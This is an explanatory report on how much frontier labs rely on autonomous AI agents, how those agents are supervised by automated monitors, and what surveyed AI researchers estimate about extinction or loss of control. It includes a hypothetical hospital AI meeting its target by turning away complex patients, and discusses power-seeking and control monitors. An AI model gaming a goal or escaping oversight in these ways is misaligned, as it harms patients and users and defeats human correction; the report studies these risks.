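Many companies build agents. The 2025 AI Agent Index describes a selection of 30 widely used agents, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on data from thousands of customers who build on the company's models. These customers write the code that calls the model in a loop and choose its tools, but they pay to use Anthropic's model. Far fewer companies train frontier models, and their decisions affect every agent that runs on those models.

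Those companies are open about aiming for autonomy. Bengio and colleagues describe them as increasingly focused on "generalist" agents, which would plan and act across almost every task that people can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets a date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. It also announces that, by the company's own measurements, OpenAI has an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been lower than the people's. These figures measure running time rather than useful work, so if a researcher starts four agents on one problem and keeps a single result, the time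 of all four counts.

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its AI research and development its model Claude performs, and reports the results in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3 ("collaborates"), the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 ("leads"), it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

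Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 ("collaborates") or above, so roughly 65% was at AL3 itself. None was at AL5.

Anthropic based these ratings on its own records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. The jump may also look more sudden than the underlying change, because if Claude's part in a typical task grew steadily, many tasks would have crossed from AL3 to AL4 at about the same time.

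In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. The Indian Express summarizes the main findings in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive.

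A twelvefold gain for staff and a twofold gain for the company can both be roughly right. If AI makes one part of a job *s* times faster, and that part used to take a fraction *p* of the time, the whole job speeds up by 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). Making half the work 12 times faster gives 1 / (0.5 + 0.042), or about 1.8. The other half, such as waiting for experiments or checking results, then takes up most of the remaining time. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. This calculation is only an illustration, and the staff may instead have overestimated their gains. According to thezvi's summary of the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

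Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* found more generally that public information on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details could help others go faster. He also wrote that most research happens within the frontier labs, which makes the rate of progress hard to judge from outside. He presumably meant research that improves the most capable models, because universities publish too much AI research for the claim to be plausible for the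 whole field. He is well placed to know about that frontier research, most of which is missing from publication counts.

### How much people still decide

There is good evidence that people still make the important decisions inside these companies. At OpenAI, they choose what to research, which results to follow up, and whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Very little of what the agents write is high-level planning.

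Agents also need help with the work that people do hand over. Among OpenAI researchers' tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of those that agents completed successfully over six months involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI doesn't separate decisive corrections from minor ones, so it's hard to tell how many of those tasks would have failed without help.

The agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform make too many decisions for people to approve by hand, so people supervise them mostly through other software. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were at work there at any one time in August 2026, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. An automated monitor checks each action before it happens, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or some 21,000 over the month. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for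 further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a person.

Ordinary users keep a closer watch, though they approve fewer actions in advance as they gain experience. In Claude Code, the coding agent that Anthropic studied in most detail, the median turn lasts about 45 seconds before the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The default settings require the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Yet the experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced advance approval with watching and stepping in. The data don't show how closely they watch, so it's unclear whether they have more control or less.

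The comparison includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it the following February. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been unusually willing to trust the tool from the start.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement was lower on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%), even though mistakes are probably harder to spot in complex work. Claude classified the actions, and manual checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true rates of involvement are probably lower. Anthropic also could not distinguish real actions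 from tests.

### Does a small number of builders mean a small risk?

Few researchers work on autonomy, and there is a decent case that this means the risk of losing control is small. Hard problems usually take sustained effort by many people, so a neglected area should progress slowly. Researchers also choose their topics, so if few choose autonomy, perhaps people who know the field don't expect it to produce results soon. And systems that hardly anyone builds have few chances to end up in charge of something important.

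Headcount is a bad measure of the effort that goes into autonomous systems. It would work fairly well for a speciality that relied on its own members, such as a branch of pure mathematics. At OpenAI, agents now run for more hours than the staff work, and the median researcher uses more than $600 of computing a day on them at customer prices. The people who build autonomous systems also benefit from better training methods and code generation developed by others.

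The argument from researchers' choices is stronger, but few universities can afford to train a frontier model, so an academic who thought autonomy was the field's most promising direction might still work on something else. The companies that can afford to train such models have chosen to work on autonomy, and their judgement should count for at least as much as that of academics. They also have a commercial reason to sound optimistic about autonomy, so their announcements are weaker evidence than their spending.

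The number of people who design a technology has little to do with how many use it. A handful of chemists developed leaded petrol, but the damage depended on how many cars burned it. One trained model can run as tens of thousands of agents at once, and demand is growing. In an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

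This removes a reason for thinking the risk is small, but it doesn't show that the risk is large, and some direct evidence about particular systems is reassuring. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July 2026 models was low, though it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

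Concentration could make the risk easier to manage, because a government can inspect a few companies more easily than thousands of laboratories. But restrictions on one system may move the work to another. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened security around Astra, then its most capable model. Over the next week, the computing power it allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. One week at one company is limited evidence, but it suggests that a rule aimed at one model could leave the total amount of such research nearly unchanged.

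### Agency as a design choice

The path from text predictor to agent is not the only one open to the field. Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. It would have two parts. A world model generates theories that might account for the available data, and an inference machine answers questions by weighing those theories:

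P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

The sum runs over all the theories. In the login example, suppose the system gives a 70% probability to an expired security certificate and 30% to an overloaded database. A restart has a 10% chance of solving the problem in the first case and an 80% chance in the second. The system would answer that a restart has a 31% chance of working (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8), but would not restart anything itself.

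The system might still develop goals unnoticed, and a forecast can change the outcome it predicts, as when a predicted election result influences voters. The proposal therefore keeps the training objective independent of interactions with the real world. People could also ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no effect, which would remove any incentive to steer events towards its own forecasts.

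A Scientist AI could also serve as a check on ordinary agents. The agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that it would cause harm, and the action goes ahead only if that probability is below a limit people have set. The paper also discusses simpler restraints that would keep developers short of building a general-purpose agent, such as limiting an agent's knowledge to one subject, allowing it fewer kinds of action or letting it plan only a short way ahead.

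This is a research plan, so it doesn't show whether a Scientist AI would be as useful as an agent, or whether a company that built one could compete. Its obvious weakness is that no training objective can stop someone from turning a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would most probably achieve some goal and carrying out the answer.

The plan better supports a narrower claim, that intelligence and agency are separable enough for serious researchers to work on one without the other. OpenAI is pursuing automated research, but it writes that the benefits don't necessarily make rapid recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, an outcome to pursue. A paper's subject doesn't show which direction its authors prefer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* would appear in a search of titles for the word "agents", but it calls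 for developers to take a different path.

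## What probability do AI authors give to extinction or loss of control?

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In the latest survey, from December 2024, the median estimate was a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, compared with 5% in October 2023. About a quarter of the 2024 respondents put the chance at 25% or higher.

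These questions are about the worst outcomes. The version about people failing to control AI drew a median estimate of 10% in 2023. It covers only a loss of control that ends in catastrophe, so the series doesn't measure how likely researchers think a less disastrous loss of control is.

### How the surveys work

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts and has run all four rounds of the survey, describes the series in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. Almost all the questions stayed the same from 2016 to 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Both rounds went to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and drew 352 respondents in 2016 and 738 in 2022.

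*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports on the third round, which was much bigger. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers answered, or 15% of those contacted. AI Impacts had added the ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI conferences and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* to the venues it drew from. The 58% of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the whole sample, which suggests that the new venues did not make the results much harder to compare with earlier ones.

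According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations for the fourth round to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses (about 10%) and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The results came out in September 2026, 21 months after the survey. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023.

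AI Impacts thinks the 2024 sample underrepresents researchers at frontier labs, because those companies publish less and less in the six venues. The results therefore describe the wider field better than they describe the labs.

Each participant answers only some of the questions, which keeps the survey short. In 2023, everyone received a question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume HLMI would exist at some point and divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each also received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

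Assigning the questions at random makes it possible to test the effect of their wording. The three groups should have roughly the same mix of opinions, so any difference between their answers comes from either the questions or chance. If AI Impacts had let people pick a question, the most worried might all have picked the same one.

### Three questions about extinction

In the general version, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Any route to that outcome counts. For example, it would count if terrorists used AI to design a virus that killed everyone, even though the AI had done exactly what its users wanted.

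The control version asks for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" will cause the same outcome. The third version is the general question with a time limit of 100 years. The results for 2023 were:

| Version | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| General, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

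Of the three versions, the control version is the closest to the question of how worried researchers are about losing control, but it counts only failures of control that lead to extinction or something about as bad. A researcher who thinks there is a 40% chance that people will lose control of some AI systems, and a one-in-four chance that this would end in permanent disempowerment, would answer 10%. Someone who thinks loss of control is unlikely but almost always fatal could give the same answer. The 10% median is therefore best read as a minimum for how likely these researchers think loss of control is, and the true figure could be a lot higher.

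It's also unclear which kinds of loss of control respondents had in mind. Some may have counted passive loss of control, in which people gradually hand decisions over to AI, as an inability to control AI, while others may have seen it as a bad choice people made freely.

### Why was the control estimate higher?

Any catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI advances, so a consistent person can't give the first a higher probability than the second. Yet the median probability for the control version of the question was twice as high as for the general version.

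Each respondent answered only one version, so no one contradicted themselves. The two groups' answers also differ less than the medians suggest. People tend to give round numbers, so there are probably many answers of 5% and 10% and few in between. The median then jumps from 5% to 10% once the share of people answering 10% or more passes one half. That share was 47% in one group and 51% in the other. The margin of error on this four-point difference is about five points either way, so chance alone could explain it.

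But we would expect the control version to get lower answers, since it leaves out misuse and every other route. If its true share were five points below the general version's, a nine-point swing would have had to occur by chance, which is very unlikely with samples this large. The two main remaining explanations are that researchers may think nearly all of the extinction risk from AI comes from loss of control, which would make the two versions effectively the same question, or that mentioning control may have pushed answers up.

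The second explanation is plausible because the control question describes a way for things to go wrong, while someone asked about "AI advances" in general has to think of one. Some respondents may also have skimmed the control question and estimated the chance of being unable to control AI, whether or not that leads to catastrophe. We can't tell from these data whether the control answers are too high or the general answers too low, so we shouldn't draw conclusions from the difference between 5% and 10%.

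Fewer people gave a probability of 10% or more when the question covered only the next 100 years, as they logically should. A commenter in *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, a LessWrong discussion, found it logically possible but far-fetched that much of the risk lies more than 100 years away. The survey's combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, which makes it even harder to see why much of the danger would come after 2123.

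The mismatch between the general version and the question about HLMI's long-run effects is more awkward, because the same people answered both. On the HLMI question, they gave "extremely bad" outcomes an average chance of 9%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that the average for the general version was 16.2%. If anything, the HLMI figure should be higher, since respondents to that question were told to assume that very powerful AI exists.

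Some respondents may think that humanity could permanently lose its power without that being extremely bad, as the LessWrong commenter suggested. Others may expect the disaster to come from AI less advanced than HLMI. The format probably matters too, because the five probabilities in the HLMI question have to add up to 100%, while the extinction question has no such constraint. Grace and colleagues describe the answers to all these questions as close to one another, which is true of the medians but much less true of these two averages.

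### A quarter of researchers account for most of the average

Answers to the general question in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). Because the answers vary so much, no single number describes the field well.

The 1,489 answers in the 2024 results averaged 18.2% across all three versions. Of these respondents, 49% gave a probability below 10%, 25% gave at least 10% but less than 25%, and 26% gave 25% or more.

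This is enough to roughly estimate how worried the last group was. Suppose the least worried half gave 3% on average and the middle quarter gave 13%. Together they contribute 4.7 points to the overall average (0.49 × 3 + 0.25 × 13). The other 13.5 points must come from the most worried 26%, so they gave about 52% on average. The 3% and 13% are guesses, but other plausible guesses lead to a similar conclusion. About half of AI authors put the risk in single digits, and a sizeable minority put it somewhere around 50%.

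The average can therefore be 18% even if few respondents gave an answer close to that. The median can also mislead, because it would be the same if everyone who answered 50% had answered 15% instead.

AI authors are far less worried than some other groups. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience a slightly reworded version of the general question, and the average answer was 50.5%. These people had chosen to attend, and they answered more than two years after the 2023 survey. It would be wrong to treat them as typical of anyone else, but the gap shows how much the estimate depends on who is answering.

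*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* covers answers to the general question from 241 language models by 33 developers. Their agreement with the 2024 median does not independently confirm it, because the models' training data probably included published polls of experts.

### Many of the people who allow for disaster are optimists

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

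Someone can consistently expect AI to turn out well and still worry about extinction. Suppose she gives 30% to an extremely good outcome, 35% to a fairly good one, 15% to a neutral one, 12% to a fairly bad one and 8% to an extremely bad one. She thinks a good outcome is more than three times as likely as a bad one, but still puts the chance of something like extinction at about one in twelve.

A little over half of the respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance were optimists, meaning they expected AI to turn out well. Optimists made up 68% of respondents, and if 48% of them gave at least 5%, that is about 33% of all respondents. In total, 58% of respondents gave at least 5%.

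In 2015, people swapped lists of researchers who were worried about AI and researchers who weren't. A researcher who says that AI will probably be very good for humanity, but that there is an 8% chance of catastrophe, could go on either list. General optimism doesn't settle how much concern is reasonable. A bridge with an 8% chance of collapse would never open, even if engineers expected it to stand. The comparison isn't exact, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the probability.

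Respondents were less sympathetic to other people's worries. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 of them to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research. Of these, 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent", and 17% answered "not much" or "hardly at all".

This doesn't necessarily contradict the extinction estimates, because the question doesn't specify whose concerns it means. Many respondents were probably thinking of the public, and someone can believe that most people fear the wrong things while having a serious fear of their own. The result partly supports the complaint that alarm about AI comes from outsiders who don't understand it, but not the claim that people who do understand it see no danger.

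### Do they accept the reasoning behind the fear?

Because a probability doesn't show why someone is worried, AI Impacts also asked about an argument by Stuart Russell in every round from 2016 to 2023. Russell, one of the Fellows in Etzioni's 2016 poll, argues that with a highly advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". This is one form of the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

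For example, suppose a hospital tells an AI system to cut its average waiting time, and the system does so by turning away patients with complicated conditions. The instruction poorly described what the hospital wanted. A manager would quickly notice the problem and change the instruction. Russell worries about systems so capable that nobody can correct the mistake in time.

Most respondents in 2023 thought the argument pointed to a "very important problem" (41%) or to one of the most important problems in the field (13%). Most also thought the problem was harder (36%) or much harder (21%) than other problems in AI. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 rated the problem as more important and more difficult than those in 2016 had.

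However, respondents in general did not think that working on this problem today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. This is reasonable for someone who expects dangerous systems to be decades away, or who thinks research will be more productive once people can study systems closer to the dangerous ones. A researcher could agree with Russell's argument and consider the problem important and hard, but still think it is best left for later.

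Respondents were more doubtful about another step in the usual argument for expecting a loss of control, that AI systems will try to gain power. In 2023, AI Impacts gave them eleven traits and asked how likely it was that at least some of the leading AI systems in 2043 would have each one. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance, although a single system with the trait would be enough. Still, someone who sees a 30% chance of power-seeking appearing at all could easily put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or 10%.

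When asked about typical leading AI systems in 2028, 61% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. About 20% thought it likely.

If AI improved very quickly after reaching human level, people would have less time to fix mistakes. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within 30 years.

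### Has concern grown since 2016?

Concern seems to have grown somewhat, but less steadily than it appears from the headline numbers. Of the risk questions, the first survey included only the one about HLMI's long-run effects. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median probability of 5% for extremely bad outcomes and 20% for extremely good ones. In 2022 and 2023, the median for extremely bad outcomes was still 5%, but the median for extremely good outcomes had fallen to 10%.

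The averages changed more:

| Question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI's effects "extremely bad" | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% |
| HLMI's effects "extremely bad" | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction, general version | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Extinction, general version | 2024 | about 750 | 10% | 18.3% |

The last number of answers is an estimate that assumes about half of the 1,489 people who answered an extinction question in 2024 got the general version, as in 2023. A Czech report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives the same 2024 median and a rounded mean of 18%.

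Concern fell between 2022 and 2023 by the measure in the first two rows. The share of respondents giving extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance dropped from 48% to 38%, despite the release of ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters about the dangers of AI between the surveys. The extinction questions are little help for this period because so few people received them in 2022, when 149 answered the general version and 162 the control version. With 150 respondents, the margin of error is about eight percentage points for any share close to half.

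The general version's median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose by only 2.1 points. A small change in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%, as it did between the two versions in 2023.

A fairer comparison uses the share of people who gave at least 10%, across all three versions. It was 51% in 2024. Combining the 2023 groups in the same way gives 46.5%, so the share rose by about 4.5 points, with a margin of error of roughly three. The answers probably did change, as long as AI Impacts divided people among the versions in similar proportions both times, but individual researchers may not have changed their minds. The response rate fell from 15% to 10%, and researchers at the leading companies were publishing less, so the two surveys may have reached somewhat different people.

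Expectations about timing have shifted much further. In the 2016 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported 2059, though the later journal article gives that date as 2060. The date then fell to 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the 2024 survey. The expected wait was therefore 45 years in 2016 and 18 years in 2024.

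In the survey averages, earlier forecasts for powerful AI don't go with greater fear of it. The forecast changed most between 2022 and 2023, when it moved 13 years earlier, yet the average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell. Perhaps that year's rapid progress persuaded some people that AI was both closer and more manageable than they had thought, but the surveys can't confirm this because they don't follow the same individuals from one round to the next.

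The 2024 answers are also getting old, because respondents gave them well before agents took on a large share of the frontier labs' own research. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. We can't infer a probability of catastrophe from that policy view, because someone could hold it whether they put the chance at 5% or 50%.

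## Where does loss of control rank among researchers' worries?

Most AI researchers worry more about what people will do with AI than about losing control of it. When a University College London (UCL) survey asked researchers what worried them most about AI, only about 3% of answers mentioned existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. But many researchers still take loss of control seriously. In an AI Impacts survey, 46% of respondents said a scenario involving a powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern.

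Both surveys took place in or just before the second half of 2024, so a change of opinion is unlikely to explain the gap. Most of it probably comes from differences in the questions.

### What researchers write in a blank box

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the UCL results. The team collected 43,325 papers posted on arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024 under general AI, machine learning, computer vision or language. These papers had 165,226 authors, and the team emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. 7,595 people started it, 5,318 finished, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. The published response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey; 5.3% of those invited finished it.

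This group is broader than the conference authors in the AI Impacts surveys. It includes scientists from other fields who apply AI tools and social scientists who study AI, although 75% of respondents said their job mostly involved AI. About 77% worked at universities or research organisations. People who post only in arXiv's robotics or multi-agent categories could not be invited, so the sample may miss some of the researchers who work most closely on autonomous systems.

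The most relevant question was open-ended: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" It received 3,718 answers. The team first tried software that groups texts by topic, but found it unhelpful and sorted the answers by hand. One researcher drew up 65 categories from 10% of the answers. The team refined these to 51 and assigned each answer to as many as three. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the categories depended on subjective judgement.

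The table has the eight most common worries and the four categories closest to loss of control.

| Worry | Share of answers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | People using AI to do harm on purpose |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | AI spreading false or misleading content |
| Jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing workers |
| Public understanding | 5.4% | Non-experts misunderstanding AI |
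| General societal impacts | 5.2% | AI reshaping relationships and social norms |
| Hype | 5.1% | Exaggerated claims about AI |
| Bias | 4.5% | Unfair outcomes from AI systems |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values and under human control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Advanced AI causing catastrophic or irreversible harm |
| Human in the loop | 1.9% | Too little human oversight of AI decisions |
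| Disempowerment | 1.0% | People losing agency or meaning to automation |

Existential risk came 16th, with about 126 answers. More people complained about hype. One respondent wrote that most people should know how AI works in the way they know how a washing machine works. Another, whose answer was classed as malicious use, was worried about people deploying much "stupider" AI for their own benefit, and said they were not worried about a rogue superintelligence.

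The 3.4% figure understates concern about loss of control, though, because the coders split that subject across several categories. Karanam points out that the 3% figure is incomplete, since a larger group worried about alignment or control. O'Donovan and colleagues' example of "human in the loop" is about people handing important decisions to algorithms, which is the passive kind of loss of control. Their example of "disempowerment" is similar.

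Together the four categories cover between 4.0% of answers, if every answer in the three smaller categories was also under alignment and control, and 10.3%, if no answer was in more than one of the four. The higher figure is probably closer. The four categories about how people use AI (malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use) add up to 26.8%, and O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers were in at least one of them, so few answers were in more than one. With a similar overlap, about 9.6% of answers would concern some form of losing control.

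That would put loss of control roughly level with misuse in the table. But a fair comparison would merge categories for other worries too, and the use of AI by people would still be far ahead, at nearly 25%.

### Are researchers more "normal" than the public debate?

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that AI researchers are much more "normal" than public debate suggests. They take the word from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that people should think of AI as a normal technology, not a potential superintelligence. On this reading, most researchers worry about who deploys today's systems and who gets hurt, as people might worry about cars or medicines.

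On risks, researchers mostly didn't think very differently from the public, though the team had expected them to. Respondents also chose from a list of ways AI could harm people's lives, which the team had borrowed from a 2023 survey of the British public. Researchers and the public had the same top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, and the researchers' was less social contact.

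The two groups disagreed more about benefits. Among researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks, compared with 57% of the British public. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey had a similar result in the United States. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 56% of the AI experts in that survey expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. These questions measure overall optimism, so they don't show where loss of control ranks.

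As in the AI Impacts surveys, optimistic researchers are often also concerned. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, in which the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's fuller report on the UCL survey, reports that researchers think it is more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits.

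The UCL answers are good evidence that extinction doesn't dominate researchers' thinking the way it dominates some headlines, but weaker evidence that researchers see AI as a normal technology. In the same survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks, is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI, so some respondents may have had something more modest in mind. Still, a researcher can worry mostly about fake videos this year and also expect AI to become very different from ordinary technologies such as cars and medicines.

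### What they say about a list of scenarios

AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability of extinction. It also described ways AI could go wrong over the next 30 years and asked how much concern each deserved. The 2023 round of the survey had 11 of these scenarios, according to *Katja Grace*, TIME's profile of the survey's leader. They included "authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population" and AI worsening economic inequality by mostly benefiting certain people.

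Portfolio gives figures for seven scenarios from the December 2024 round:

| Scenario | Share saying it deserves substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 83% |
| Large-scale manipulation of public opinion | 77% |
| Dangerous groups get powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 69–72% |
| Authoritarian regimes control their populations | 69–72% |
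| Growing inequality | 69–72% |
| A powerful AI with badly set goals | 46% |
| An AI that causes a catastrophe | 43% |

The last two scenarios are the closest to loss of control, and they rank lowest. Respondents evidently distinguished between scenarios rather than rating everything on an alarming list "extreme", since false information is 37 percentage points ahead of the powerful AI with badly set goals.

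The 30-year limit probably doesn't explain why these two rank low. The same survey's combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 2042, well within the 30 years. But some respondents expected it much later and may have left out dangers they would have counted without a deadline.

O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the 2023 AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as forecasters with privileged knowledge, for being run by an organisation that focuses on existential risk, and for leaving no room for other ways of thinking about risk. The first objection has some force against the extinction questions. The last is harder to accept given the list, because a survey designed only to draw out fears of extinction would be unlikely to include deepfakes and inequality, which came out ahead in the results.

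### How 3% and 46% can both be true

Suppose ten researchers first name their biggest worry, then say whether each of two scenarios deserves substantial or extreme concern.

| Researcher | Biggest worry | False information? | Powerful AI with badly set goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Fake videos | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Criminals using AI | Yes | Yes |
| Chloe | Job losses | Yes | No |
| Dev | Biased hiring software | Yes | No |
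| Emma | Losing control of AI | Yes | Yes |
| Farid | Privacy | Yes | No |
| Gita | Hype | No | No |
| Hugo | Careless use | Yes | Yes |
| Ines | Inequality | No | No |
| Jun | A few companies with too much power | Yes | Yes |

Five of the ten think that a powerful AI with badly set goals deserves serious concern, but only Emma names loss of control as her biggest worry. Ana, Ben, Hugo and Jun share this concern but each worry more about something else.

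In a group of ten, each answer counts for 10%. If 20 more researchers joined, and ten of them thought the AI scenario deserved serious concern but none named it first, the share naming loss of control first would fall to about 3% (one in 30). The share taking it seriously would stay at 50%.

False information falls just as far in the example, where eight of the ten think it deserves serious concern but only Ana names it first. The same happens in the real surveys, where it gets 83% on the AI Impacts list but only 8.8% of the UCL answers. The UCL survey asked for one worry and sorted the answers into 51 categories, so even the most common worry got less than 11%. The 3% is better compared with that figure than with 100%.

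Respondents could also take "most" to mean the most likely harm, the worst one, or the one they think of most often. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% might well name misinformation because she sees it every day, even if she also takes the risk of catastrophe seriously.

The UCL survey, even at 10%, is strong evidence against the claim that AI researchers are preoccupied with AI takeover, and the 46% is strong evidence against the claim that hardly any of them take the danger seriously. Neither figure supports the opposite extreme. Researchers can say that a scenario deserves substantial concern without expecting it to happen.

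The example shows that the two results are compatible, but not that individual researchers answer this way, because UCL and AI Impacts surveyed different people. A small poll by the technology news site Cybernews comes closer to showing this. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, Cybernews put both kinds of question to the same 103 researchers, who had published or contributed to papers on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, most of them thought the major risks came from how people might use AI and from its effects on society. Yet 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Only 7.8% found it not at all plausible.

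The poll had so few respondents that the 30.4% has a margin of error of about nine points, even if the sample was random. But the pattern is what we would expect from the example, and the poll is nearly two years more recent than the AI Impacts survey.

### How risk specialists rank the dangers

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked a more specialised group of 272 experts to compare 24 AI risks directly. Their study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was led from MIT and the University of Queensland. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds (here three), see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own.

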